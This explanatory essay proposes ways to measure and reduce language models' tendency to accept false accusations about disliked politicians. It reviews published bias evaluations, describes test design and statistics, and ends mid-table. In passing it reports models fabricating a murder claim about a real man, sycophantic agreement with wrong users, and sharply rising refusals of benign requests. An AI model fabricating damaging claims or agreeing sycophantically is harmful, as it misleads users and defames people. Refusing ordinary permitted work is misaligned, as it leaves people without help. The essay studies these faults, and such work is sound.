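OpenAI doesn't want its models to lean politically in any direction. It wrote about 500 questions for *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), on 100 topics drawn from party platforms and from cultural issues such as parenting. Each topic has five questions: one neutral, one mildly liberal, one mildly conservative, and one emotionally charged in each direction. The neutral question on immigration is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative one is about why the government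 doesn't use the military when "our country is being invaded."

GPT-5 thinking then grades each answer for five kinds of bias, using reference answers that OpenAI wrote. Suppose a user asks what legal trouble Grask has been in, and the model calmly answers that a court fined him $40,000 over charity money, when no such fine exists.

| Kind of bias | What the grader looks for | Would it catch the invented fine? |
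|---|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's political view | No, the user hasn't expressed one |
| User escalation | Amplifying the user's slant | No, the question is neutral |
| Personal political expression | Presenting political opinions as the model's own | No, the fine is a claim of fact |
| Asymmetric coverage | Leaving out legitimate viewpoints | Probably not, because a fine isn't a viewpoint |
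| Political refusal | Declining to answer without a good reason | No, the model answered |

OpenAI notes that bias can appear "even when individual facts are correct", and it designed the test to find that kind of bias. The test can find loaded language or one-sided arguments, but a falsehood in a neutral tone can pass. The test also leaves out web search, which could turn up either the court record that clears Grask or the blog post that accuses him.

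Scores run from 0 to 1, with 1 the most biased. In the worst case, o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o 0.107. The two GPT-5 models OpenAI tested scored about 30% lower than the older ones. The grading is strict enough that even the reference answers scored above zero. Models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and worse on charged ones, especially charged liberal ones. That matters for Grask because people who ask about a disliked senator are more likely to be angry. But we can't tell from the scores whether the model gave angry users more false facts or just matched their tone.

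OpenAI also applied the method to real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias. Most of these conversations have nothing to do with politics, which lowers the figure. If, for example, 1% of responses concerned politics and all the bias were in those, up to 1% of political responses could be biased. An overall rate of 0.01% would also mean 100,000 biased responses in every billion.

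### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's test is closer to a name swap, because it compares answers to matching requests from opposite political sides. One pair concerns Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and include requests for persuasive essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. To count as even-handed, a model had to give both requests similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The grader separately recorded whether an answer acknowledged opposing views, for example with "however" or "although", and whether the model refused.

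Even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers, more than any other model. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%, compared with 5% for Opus 4.1 and 3% for Sonnet 4.5. Grok 4 almost never refused.

Anthropic's use of its own model as the grader doesn't seem to have mattered much. When GPT-5 graded a sample of the same answers, it agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. A bigger problem for the comparison is that Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts, and Claude's included instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Gemini's top score is therefore more impressive, and GPT-5 might have done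 better with similar instructions. Anthropic also tested only single questions, mostly on American politics, and acknowledges that other measures of bias could give quite different results.

### A pair of answers that could pass

Suppose Grask and Quillane belong to opposite parties. A tester asks for a persuasive essay on why Grask's handling of the veterans' charity makes him unfit for office, and then for the same essay about Quillane. The accusation is false in both cases.

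The essays on Grask and Quillane each have four paragraphs. The Grask essay treats the false accusation of theft as fact, describes the veterans who went without help, and ends with a "however" sentence noting that his supporters point to his work on rural clinics. The Quillane essay explains that no public record supports the accusation against her, but still argues that she should have published the charity's accounts sooner, and ends with a qualification that uses "although".

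Both answers engage with the request at similar length and acknowledge another side, and neither refuses, so the pair could pass on all three of Anthropic's measures. An attentive grader might notice that one essay accepts the accusation while the other rejects it, but then mark the pair down because the essay on Quillane argues less forcefully. The developer could raise the even-handedness score either by correcting the essay on Grask or by making the essay on Quillane equally false, though Anthropic's wish for factual accuracy favours the correction.

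The measure of opposing views could even reward unequal hedging, because it counts the share of all answers that contain a caveat. A model that hedged every answer about Quillane's side and none about Grask's would score 50%, which is higher than any of the six models scored.

The same test could also penalise a model for being accurate. If one senator had a fraud conviction and the other had a clean record, an accurate pair of essays would offer much stronger evidence against the first. A grader checking for equal strength might mark this as bias unless it had the facts or looked them up.

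An average can hide a few serious failures. If 20 of the 1,350 pairs contained a false accusation against only one side and the grader failed them all, the even-handedness score would fall by about 1.5 percentage points. That is about half the three-point spread among the top four models, which Anthropic regards as very small.

### Newer models and newer tests

Both companies' scores above are for models from 2025 or earlier, and none covers GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and both tested versions of GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, and scheduled o3's retirement for August. Anthropic has published a political bias assessment with each new model since Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so its results are easier to follow over time. In March 2026, OpenAI released tests of how well models follow the Model Spec as a whole.

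OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of three models released that July, describes a more realistic test. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, with the users' permission, removed the last reply from each, and had GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model, write a new one. An automatic grader then looked for content that broke the company's rules. OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would violate its harassment policy.

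This approach has a clear advantage over using invented questions, because it includes the hostile, leading and badly worded questions that people really ask. But the harassment figure is a poor guide to false accusations, because a polite paragraph about an invented conviction might pass. The grader would need to check court records or news reports to catch it.

### A test with an invented lawsuit

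The nearest company-style test of factual caution is the check on Apertus, the open Swiss model. Testers raised a nonexistent lawsuit in a two-stage prompt, and the model rejected it almost every time in all but one language. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes this as one of several manual tests that informed the decision to release the models. Testers also looked for biographies that identified a real person correctly but got their life wrong, as when ChatGPT gave Arve Hjalmar Holmen's correct home town but falsely said he had committed two murders.

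This covers accepting a false premise and fabricating, two of the behaviours that matter for Grask. In the biography test, the models mostly refused to write anything. When they did write, they added disclaimers or produced text that a reader couldn't reasonably connect to a real person.

The models did worse in Serbian than in English, German, French and Italian. They also failed to correct harmful health advice reliably in Serbian, so the weakness isn't limited to claims about people. A politician discussed mostly in a smaller language might therefore get less protection than an equally disliked one in Germany or France, regardless of any bias the model has for or against either.

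Xu and colleagues describe their results in words, without counts, so "quasi-universal" rejection could mean that the models accepted one false lawsuit in 20 or one in 500. They also don't break down how the results varied between names, which a study of the caution gap would need to explain.

The good results may also partly reflect a general tendency to refuse. On the hard part of OR-Bench, a collection of requests that tend to look more dangerous than they are, the final 8-billion-parameter model refused 81.5% of the time and the 70-billion-parameter one 67.6%, up from 3.6% and 2.9% after the first stage of post-training. Some of these requests deserve a refusal, but the increase shows that the models became much more reluctant to answer. A model this reluctant might decline to write a biography of a private person even if it had checked nothing about them.

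Private people are also an easier case than politicians. The Apertus team filters and masks personal information in its training data, so the models should have little information, true or false, about an ordinary person. The same approach wouldn't work for Grask, because users have good reasons to ask about a senator's record, and refusing to answer would hide his real conduct along with the rumours.

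## How could the difference be measured?

A tester could measure the caution gap by giving a model the same false accusations about disliked and liked figures and comparing how often it accepts them for each group. The test also needs true claims and false praise. Without them, the tester couldn't tell whether the model is too ready to accept bad news about Senator Grask, accepts any claim about him, or answers "yes" too often in general.

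### Matching the people and the claims

The tested model would rate a long list of public figures, each in a new conversation, and the tester would keep those with clearly low or high ratings. The tester would then pair each disliked figure with a liked one who holds a similar office in the same country, appears in the news about as often and has an equally clean record on the kind of misconduct in the test. Both groups would need politicians from the left and the right, because if nearly all the disliked figures were conservatives, the test would measure how the model treats conservatives.

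Every claim is either damaging or flattering, and either true or false. Suppose the claims in the bottom row are true of both Quillane and Grask.

| | Damaging | Flattering |
|---|---|---|
| False | A court fined the senator $40,000 for taking money from a veterans' charity | The senator gave $40,000 in savings to a veterans' charity |
| True | The senator's campaign filed its 2021 accounts three months late | An auditor praised the campaign's 2023 accounts |

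The claims in each row have the same subject, so they differ mainly in whether they help or hurt the senator. All four can also be checked, unlike some of the compliments in Chang and colleagues' study of world leaders.

A tester can give a model the same false claim about two real people, one disliked and one not. True claims are harder to match, because a real event, such as a fine, happened to only one of them. The best substitute is probably a fine the other person received, of similar size, from about the same year and with similar coverage. To match plausibility, human raters could judge how likely each claim would be if it were about "a senator", without knowing which one.

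The accusations against liked and disliked figures also have to match in topic. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Lai (2026) asked four models whether each of 1,421 real celebrity stories and 379 real hard-news articles from the same collection was real or fake. GPT-5.2 called 20.9% of the celebrity stories fake but only 12.1% of the hard news. DeepSeek-V3.2 did so for 17.5% and 7.4%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no clear difference. Rewriting 50 of the celebrity stories in a hard-news style didn't help, and GPT-5.2 called even more of them fake. If the accusations against disliked figures were mostly about affairs and those against liked figures mostly about budgets, a model like GPT-5.2 might seem to favor the disliked figures because of the topic alone.

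### Three ways to ask

The tester asks about each claim in three ways, each time in a new conversation: an open question about the senator's legal troubles, a yes-or-no question about the fine, and a question asking why the senator took the money. The flattering claims need equivalent questions, such as why Grask gave away his savings. For true claims, the "why" question has a true premise, so a model is wrong to reject it.

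The tester runs everything twice, with web search off and then on. The first run tests what the model produces from memory, and the second is closer to what users get from a chatbot. A gap that appears only with search on could come from the pages the search returns, since a search for Grask finds more hostile ones. To check this, the tester can save one set of search results, swap the names in it and give the model both versions. Any remaining difference must come from the names. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes a similar control, which uses a fixed list to replace each real name with a fictional one and leaves the rest of the text unchanged.

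Testers also need to ask each question several times. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example in which questions range evenly from very hard to very easy. Asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. Unlimited repeats would cut it by only two-thirds, because the score also depends on which questions the testers chose.

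Some testers instead turn down the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. Miller advises against this because it can distort the scores. A low temperature doesn't guarantee stable answers either. Lai set the temperature to zero, but when DeepSeek-V3.2 rejudged the 249 real celebrity stories it had called fake, it changed its verdict on 94. Rerunning only the mistakes will always make the results look somewhat better, because some mistakes were due to chance, so a tester should rerun the correct answers too.

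### Five scores

| Score | What the tester counts |
|---|---|
| Fabrication | Open answers that contain a false claim about the person, with damaging and flattering claims counted separately |
| False acceptance | False claims that the model confirms or takes for granted |
| Hedging | Answers that mention a claim and mark it as uncertain, with true and false claims counted separately |
| Abstention | Answers that don't say whether the claim is true |
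| Calibration | The difference between the probability the model gives to claims and the share of them that are true |

The tester should count hedging on false and well-documented accusations separately, because a model can be unfair by stating false accusations against Grask without hedging or by hedging well-documented ones against Quillane. The tester should also report the abstention rate, because a model can lower its false acceptance rate just by refusing to answer.

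To measure calibration, the tester asks the model how likely each claim is to be true. Suppose half the damaging claims in each group are true, and the model's estimates average 65% for claims about disliked figures and 45% for claims about liked ones. Its estimates are then, on average, 15 points too high for disliked figures and 5 points too low for liked ones. Averages can hide errors that cancel out, so the tester should also check narrower bands, such as all the claims the model rated between 80% and 90%.

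The prompt should state that half the claims are true, because a model has no other way of knowing how the tester chose them. But models don't always use such information well. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether German texts came from a human or an AI, telling them in some prompts that 20% of the texts were AI-written and in others that 80% were. Raising the share from 20% to 80% should make the odds that a text is AI-written 16 times higher. Base models changed their odds by less than that, and most post-trained models by more. If post-trained models also overreact to what they have learned about a person's reputation, they could overestimate how likely Grask is to be guilty, even when his reputation is some evidence of guilt.

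### The caution gap and the interaction

Suppose that the test gives these rates of false acceptance for three models. All the numbers are invented.

| | Damaging, disliked | Damaging, liked | Flattering, disliked | Flattering, liked | Caution gap | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12% | 7% | 4% | 9% | 5 points | 10 points |
| Model B | 12% | 7% | 9% | 4% | 5 points | 0 points |
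| Model C | 7% | 7% | 3% | 13% | 0 points | 10 points |

The caution gap is the difference between the first two columns. The interaction subtracts the same difference for flattering claims. For Model A,

$$\text{caution gap} = 12\% - 7\% = 5 \text{ points}$$

$$\text{interaction} = (12\% - 7\%) - (4\% - 9\%) = 10 \text{ points}$$

Model A accepts more false accusations against disliked figures and more false praise of liked ones, as one would expect if reputation affected its answers.

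Model B has the same caution gap, but it also accepts more false praise about disliked figures. It is less careful with everything about them, perhaps because the tester matched the two groups badly and the model knows less about the disliked one. Because the interaction is zero, their bad reputation probably isn't the cause. The extra false accusations would still harm people in the disliked group, so the caution gap matters even when the interaction is zero.

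Model C has the same interaction as Model A, but it treats false accusations against liked and disliked figures equally, so the whole difference comes from false praise. A tester who reported only the interaction would wrongly suggest that Model C was harder on disliked figures than on liked ones in handling accusations. GPT-4o behaved a little like Model C in Chang and colleagues' experiment.

### Poor discrimination or a low threshold

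A model that accepts 12% of the false accusations against disliked figures might be bad at telling true accusations from false ones, or it might be too ready to accept accusations of any kind. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements under uncertainty, separates the two. It needs the share of true claims that the model accepts, H, and the share of false claims that it accepts, F:

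$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(z(H) + z(F)\bigr)$$

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the model distinguishes true claims from false ones, and the response threshold, c, measures its overall tendency to reject claims.

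The caution gap of five points could arise in either of these ways:

| | True accusations accepted | False accusations accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked figures | 70% | 7% | 2.00 | 0.48 |
| Disliked figures, lower threshold | 80% | 12% | 2.02 | 0.17 |
| Disliked figures, lower sensitivity | 60% | 12% | 1.43 | 0.46 |

In the second row, the model tells true accusations from false ones equally well for both groups but accepts more of both kinds about disliked figures. A developer could fix that by raising the threshold of evidence for accepting those accusations, though the model would then miss some true ones. The lower threshold might be partly justified if accusations against disliked figures are true more often. In the third row, the threshold is about the same for both groups, but the model accepts more false accusations and rejects more true ones when the figure is disliked.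 It needs better information about disliked figures, and a stricter threshold would make it miss even more true accusations.

Overall accuracy can hide such differences. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe two models that were almost equally accurate (65% and 64%) at deciding when to use a software tool. One rarely used the tool, even when it should have, while the other used it most of the time, often when it shouldn't have. Sensitivity can also be negative, which means that a model accepts false claims more often than true ones. Similarly, Laubrock found that the models' answers often ranked the German texts the wrong way round.

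Psychologists already use a version of this design with people. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) had 274 American Democrats and Republicans judge 80 headlines, with 20 in each combination of true or false and pro-Democrat or pro-Republican. They measured bias as the difference between a person's threshold for headlines that suited their party and for those that didn't. This bias averaged 0.66, about twice the difference in thresholds between the first two rows of the table. When someone accepted none of the N headlines in a group, the researchers replaced 0% with 1/(2N), because z is infinite at 0%. A careful model that accepts no false accusations would need the same correction.

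People's politics seem to affect their threshold much more than their sensitivity. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* reports that people were more likely to call a headline true if it matched their ideology, but were no better or worse at telling true headlines from false ones. In *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, political agreement had an effect of about 0.66 on how readily people believed politicians' statements and about 0.08 on how well they told true statements from false ones. If reputation affects models in the same way, the second row of the table is the more likely result.

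### How many claims the test needs

A difference between 12% and 7% could be due to chance if the test is small. Testers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size, and a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. The number of independent false accusations needed in each group is then

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \bigl(0.12\times 0.88 + 0.07\times 0.93\bigr)}{(0.12 - 0.07)^2} \approx 535$$

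where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for that significance level and power. *evalci* (2026), a free programming library for comparing models, includes a calculation of this kind. The interaction of ten points is twice as large as the caution gap, so detecting it takes only about 230 false claims in each of its four cells. More careful models need larger tests. If the two rates were 2% and 1%, each group would need about 2,300 accusations.

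These figures assume that every claim is independent of the others, which isn't true if several concern the same person. A model that accepts one false story about Grask is probably more likely to accept another. In the invented-lawsuit test described in *Apertus 1.5*, for example, the results varied a great deal from name to name. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard correction, called the design effect:

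$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho\,(k - 1)$$

where k is the number of claims per person and ρ is the correlation between the results for two claims about the same person. With an invented correlation of 0.1, the test would need:

| False accusations per person | Design effect | Accusations per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 535 | 535 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 750 | 150 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1,020 | 102 |
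| 50 | 5.9 | 3,160 | 63 |

Adding more accusations can't make up for too few people. With six people in a group, even an unlimited number of accusations would give no more information than 60 independent ones. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters, and here each person is a cluster. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual confidence intervals are unreliable for small test sets with related questions, and recommends a Bayesian method that accounts for clusters. Ignoring the clusters can make a result look far more certain than it is. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct margin of error was three times the one that ignored clustering.

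Swapping names reduces the number of accusations needed. The tester gives the model the same false accusation about Quillane and about Grask and compares the two answers directly, which removes the differences in difficulty between accusations. If the paired answers have a correlation of 0.3, about 380 pairs would give the same statistical power as 535 separate accusations in each group, before any correction for multiple accusations about the same person.

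A tester should decide in advance which comparison matters most. Five scores with search on and off make ten comparisons per model. If there were no real differences, ten independent comparisons would still have about a 40% chance of producing at least one result that passes the 5% test. *evalci* can correct for this if the tester enters all the comparisons, not just the interesting ones.

### A lean towards "no"

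Yes-or-no questions are easy to grade, but models don't treat the two words equally. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether five models share the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey asks. The questions were about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause was valid or void. When Braun reworded the English questions so that "no" replaced the second option, the models chose that option 31% to 203% more often. Four of the five also favoured "no" when the question began "Do you disagree", where "no" means agreement. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

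Song, Yu and Yoon (2024), in *Large Language Models are Skeptics*, found a related bias toward rejecting statements when models judged them against a passage of text. GPT-4 rejected 26% of the true statements and accepted 18% of the false ones, although both sets required the same knowledge.

If a model leans towards "no" equally for everyone, its caution gap can shrink without the model becoming fairer. If the lean raises the threshold c by 0.5 for both groups, the rates of 12% and 7% fall to 4.7% and 2.4%. The caution gap drops from 5 points to 2.3, although the difference between the thresholds hasn't changed. A test based only on yes-or-no questions could therefore easily miss a gap that shows up in ordinary conversation.

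One remedy is to ask every question in reverse as well. Dong and colleagues did this with 16 models, asking both whether using a tool was wise and whether it was a mistake. Reluctance to accept the claim raises the threshold in both versions, whereas a bias towards answering "no" raises it in one and lowers it in the other. If a model's threshold is 0.9 when asked whether an accusation is true and 0.1 when asked whether it is false, the real threshold is the average, 0.5, and the bias towards "no" is 0.4. In four of the 16 models, the apparent caution was almost entirely a bias towards "no". The other twelve were still cautious after the correction.

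Changing the labels is less reliable. In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025) had five models play survey respondents and judge whether news headlines were positive or negative. The models rated 39.9% of the headlines as positive on a six-point scale, but only 24.6% when they had to choose between the letters K and L. So the models leaned towards negative verdicts as well as towards the word "no". This is another reason to include flattering claims and to ask for a probability as well as a verdict.

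### Bias in the grader

A large test produces tens of thousands of free-text answers, so the tester will probably need a model to grade them. The grader may have the same bias as the models it grades, and that bias is especially likely to affect how it judges hedges.

In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave ten models sentences in which someone considered a statement "likely", "possible" or "doubtful". The models had to estimate how probable the speaker thought the statement was, regardless of whether it was true. Across the six best models, the estimates averaged 7 points lower when the statement was false than when it was true. People made the same mistake to a much smaller extent. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

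A grader that is inclined to believe Grask took the money could read "Grask may have taken the money" as a stronger accusation than the same words about Quillane. The tester can avoid much of this by replacing the name with "the senator" before grading and asking the grader only which words mark the claim as uncertain. Some answers will still identify the person through other details. To find out how much that matters, the tester can give the grader the same answer under both names. Any difference between the two grades is the grader's bias, and the tester should report it beside the caution gap.

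The grader also needs the facts to judge whether a claim is true, which is a separate question. In one experiment in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a model had to spot false answers to questions. Its score, averaged across true and false answers, was 0.919 when it had a correct answer for comparison, 0.852 when it had the source material, and 0.645 when it had neither. But a reference text didn't help when the task was to check sentences against a whole news article. A grader given only the reference scored 0.552, and one given nothing scored 0.565. A short record for each claim, such as "no court has fined Senator Grask", should therefore work better than a reference biography.

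Even a good record won't help if the grader ignores it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) shows that model graders often fail to follow a reference answer that conflicts with what they learned in training. If a grader has learned a false rumour about someone, it could mark a correct denial as wrong. Human graders who don't know the purpose of the test should check a sample of the grades, including equal numbers of grades for disliked and liked figures.

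### Events after the training cutoff

Models also make mistakes about events after their knowledge cutoff, the date their training data ends. For example, a model without web search may wrongly deny that a court convicted a politician last month. If disliked figures have more scandals after the cutoff, a model will miss more true accusations against them and seem less sensitive, simply because its training data doesn't include those events.

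The size of this problem is uncertain. *RealFactBench* (2025) reports a sharp fall in fact-checking performance on claims from after the cutoff. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) found the opposite for GPT-4o, which correctly judged 72.57% of the claims from before its cutoff and 80.45% of those from after it. Perhaps the newer claims were easier, or OpenAI had updated the model.

Published cutoff dates are not precise enough to show whether a model's training data covered a particular event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a model that normally denied knowing about events from November 2023 onwards. After a hint about its cutoff, it gave details of a mid-November meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. Asking the model isn't reliable either. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B answered questions about events after mid-2021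 no better than chance, but still claimed to know the facts about events from the next seven quarters.

True claims are safer to use if they date from at least a year before the model's training cutoff and tests show that the model can recall comparable news from the same months. False claims about events after the cutoff can be useful, though, because the model can't have learned them as rumours. If it accepts such an accusation, it must be relying on general impressions.

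*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reports a check in which a model judged false claims about recent events and named the basis for each verdict. In the final set of 240 false claims, the model cited a specific remembered fact for one, general knowledge for 122 and a resemblance to known conspiracy theories for nine. It said it had no reliable basis for the other 108. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but the check could help a tester remove claims that the model can rule out without knowing anything about the person.

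### A test with invented people

No matter how closely a tester matches real politicians, the disliked ones will differ from the liked ones in ways nobody measured. To show that reputation causes the difference in caution, a researcher would have to assign reputations at random, which is possible only with fictional people.

The researcher invents 100 politicians and writes a plain factual record for each one, with the same mix of minor failures and achievements. Another model writes two versions of a set of articles about them. In version A, 50 of the politicians get hostile coverage that calls them arrogant, cold or out of touch, and the other 50 get warm coverage. In version B, the two groups swap. Neither version accuses anyone of a crime. The researcher trains one copy of an open model on each version and has both copies rate all 100 politicians, to confirm that the coverage affected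 the ratings as intended, before running the test.

Every politician is disliked in one copy and liked in the other, so any bias against a name such as "Vladimir" affects the disliked and liked groups equally. Both copies were trained on the same amount of text about each person, so fame can't explain a difference between the groups. The researcher knows which claims are true because the records contain everything that happened to these people. If the copies accept more false accusations about whoever had the hostile coverage, the coverage must be the cause.

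The researcher could train the copies the way Slocum and colleagues taught a model false facts. They used 40,000 documents for each fact, which would provide 400 articles for each of 100 politicians. That might be too few to create a firm reputation, and the researcher would have to run a trial to find out. Slocum and colleagues also found that models learned false facts best when the documents agreed with one another and stated the fact directly. It made little difference whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. The researcher should therefore make the hostile articles consistent, and needn't worry much about realistic bylines.

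Mixing in unrelated documents reduces the side effects of training on a lot of text about one subject. But according to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), it also affects how well the model learns the new material. A researcher could train several pairs of copies with different shares of hostile articles, from 10% to 90%. A caution gap that grew steadily with the share of hostile articles would be more convincing than one that appeared only in the most extreme pair.

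Hostile coverage might still count as weak evidence of guilt, as Grask's unpopularity does. To correct for this, the researcher could add a second set of invented politicians to the training text, some of them convicted of crimes, and make convictions equally common among the liked and the disliked. A model that learned from this set would have less reason to treat unpopularity as a sign of crime. However, the model might not learn this pattern, because 100 invented careers are very little text compared with its pretraining data.

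This experiment would show whether hostile text can cause a caution gap, but not how large the gap is for any real politician, so the test with real names is still necessary.

### Keeping the false claims from spreading

A list of several hundred believable false accusations against real people could do harm. If a researcher published it as an appendix, other websites might copy it without the word "false", and developers might collect it as training text for later models. Training on the list would also ruin the test, because a later model could accept an accusation simply from having been trained on it.

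The safest course is to publish the invented-people version in full and keep the accusations about real people private. Laubrock similarly couldn't release the student messages and newspaper articles in his main experiments, so he repeated the central analyses on public statements that anyone can download. For the version with real names, a researcher can publish the scores and the sentence templates with the names removed, and share the full list with other researchers who agree not to pass it on.

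To limit harm from the testing, the researcher should use accounts whose conversations the company doesn't use for training, leave out private individuals, and store each false accusation with a correction, so that a leaked file would also contain the truth. Live web search is riskier because the model may send the accusation to a search engine thousands of times, which could conceivably produce an autocomplete suggestion like "scam" in the Munich case. Saved search results are therefore better than live ones for the false accusations.

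## Could training remove the difference, and at what cost?

Training could probably reduce the difference in how careful models are about liked and disliked figures, but nobody appears to have tried this with false accusations. The evidence comes from work on related faults, such as agreeing with a user's wrong answer. Most remedies can also seem to work when they have only made the model equally careless about Senator Grask and Senator Quillane, or equally unwilling to discuss them.

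### Training on pairs of prompts

Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer to two prompts that differ only in something irrelevant. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used it to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They asked a model a multiple-choice question and saved its answer. They then added a remark saying the user preferred a wrong option, and trained the model to give the saved answer anyway. Training raised the rate at which the model avoided the user's wrong answer from 67.8% to 79.5% for Gemma 3 27B, and from 86.0% to 89.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Accuracy on ordinary questions rose by about a percentage point for Gemma and fell by about a point for Gemini.

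A developer could use almost the same procedure for users who despise Grask. The model would answer a neutral question about the charity money, and the developer would train it to give the same answer to a user who begins by calling Grask a thief. This works only if the neutral answer is right. Irpan and colleagues warn that the method can make a model consistently unsafe, because the model learns to repeat whatever it wrote the first time. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) cites an experiment by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made already sycophantic models more sycophantic.

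Swapping names is harder, because neither senator's name is the neutral version. If the developer trains the model to treat Grask as it treats Quillane, Grask will also get any undeserved leniency that Quillane gets. Using "a senator" as the neutral version avoids that, but trains the model to ignore all its information about either senator.

*Position* (2026) writes the general requirement as

$$f(g(x)) = f(x) \quad\text{for all } x$$

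where x is the prompt, f is the model's output and g is a change that shouldn't matter. A change of name qualifies only if the relevant facts are the same for both people. Suppose a court had convicted Grask of fraud and nobody had ever accused Quillane of anything. If the model had to give the same probability of a conviction, q, for both, its total squared error would be (1 − q)² + q², which is lowest when q is 50%. The model would then doubt a real conviction and suspect an innocent woman.

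Training should therefore reward the model for applying the same standard of evidence to both senators, rather than for giving the same answer about both. A developer could invent short files, containing for example an anonymous post or a court record, and make one version of each file for each senator. The model would lose points for giving different verdicts on files that differ only in the name, and earn points for distinguishing a file that contains a conviction from one that contains only a rumour.

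### When the model learns to ignore good evidence

Gupta and colleagues' own experiments suggest that the pairs with different facts are essential. The researchers trained two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with four kinds of consistency training. Earlier studies had tested models trained this way only with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, so Gupta and colleagues also used hints that pointed to the right one.

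Before training, the models followed both right and wrong hints more than half the time on questions they got wrong without a hint. Training reduced the influence of both by about the same amount. If anything, right hints lost slightly more, by up to seven percentage points. The models learned to give hints less weight but not when to follow them, because ignoring all hints is the easiest way to satisfy this kind of training. A model trained mostly to resist false accusations against Grask could similarly learn to dismiss true ones.

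Rewarding correct answers might avoid this. Gupta and colleagues cite a study by Qian Wang and others that rewarded models for correct answers and gave them right hints half the time. Those models still did well when the hint was right. But when Gupta and colleagues used the correct answers to choose training examples for one of their own methods, this mostly made the training less effective against wrong hints.

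The improvement also depended on where the hint appeared. In training, the hint always came before the question. When it came at the end of the prompt instead, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of the influence of wrong hints. A developer who trains a model on direct questions about Grask should therefore also test requests for profiles and speeches, and prompts where the accusation comes last.

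### Equal treatment of political opposites

The closest published remedy comes from *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and the University of California, Berkeley. The researchers tested models on matching requests about political opposites, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism. They trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, to be more even-handed by using two rewards. For the first, an AI judge compared each answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning example and gave the most points to answers midway between the two. The second rewarded helpfulness. Each used only about 500 training prompts.

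| Model | Even-handed framing | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5.5, for comparison | 38.0% | 76.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the answers during training and GPT-5.5 judged them in the final test, so the model hadn't just learned what the test judge scores highly. Neither reward worked alone. With only the first, the model tended to hedge and refuse, which looks balanced but isn't helpful. With only the second, it adopted whatever view the prompt invited.

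Neither reward checks whether a statement is true, and aiming for the midpoint could create false balance. If one example says Grask stole the charity money and the other says no record supports this, an answer halfway between them might say that "serious questions remain". That answer would leave Grask under suspicion if he were innocent, and would cast doubt on a proven crime if he had stolen the money.

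### A wrong accusation costs nine points

Consistency training targets the difference between the names, while penalties for wrong answers target guessing in general. Under the rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence the model needs before it answers. If an accusation has probability p of being true, stating it has an expected score of

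$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} \;=\; \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when p is above t. Setting t at 0.9 gives the nine-point penalty discussed earlier. A developer could set a stricter t of 0.99 for damaging claims, which would raise the cost to 99 points:

| Probability that the accusation is true | Expected score, t = 0.9 | Expected score, t = 0.99 |
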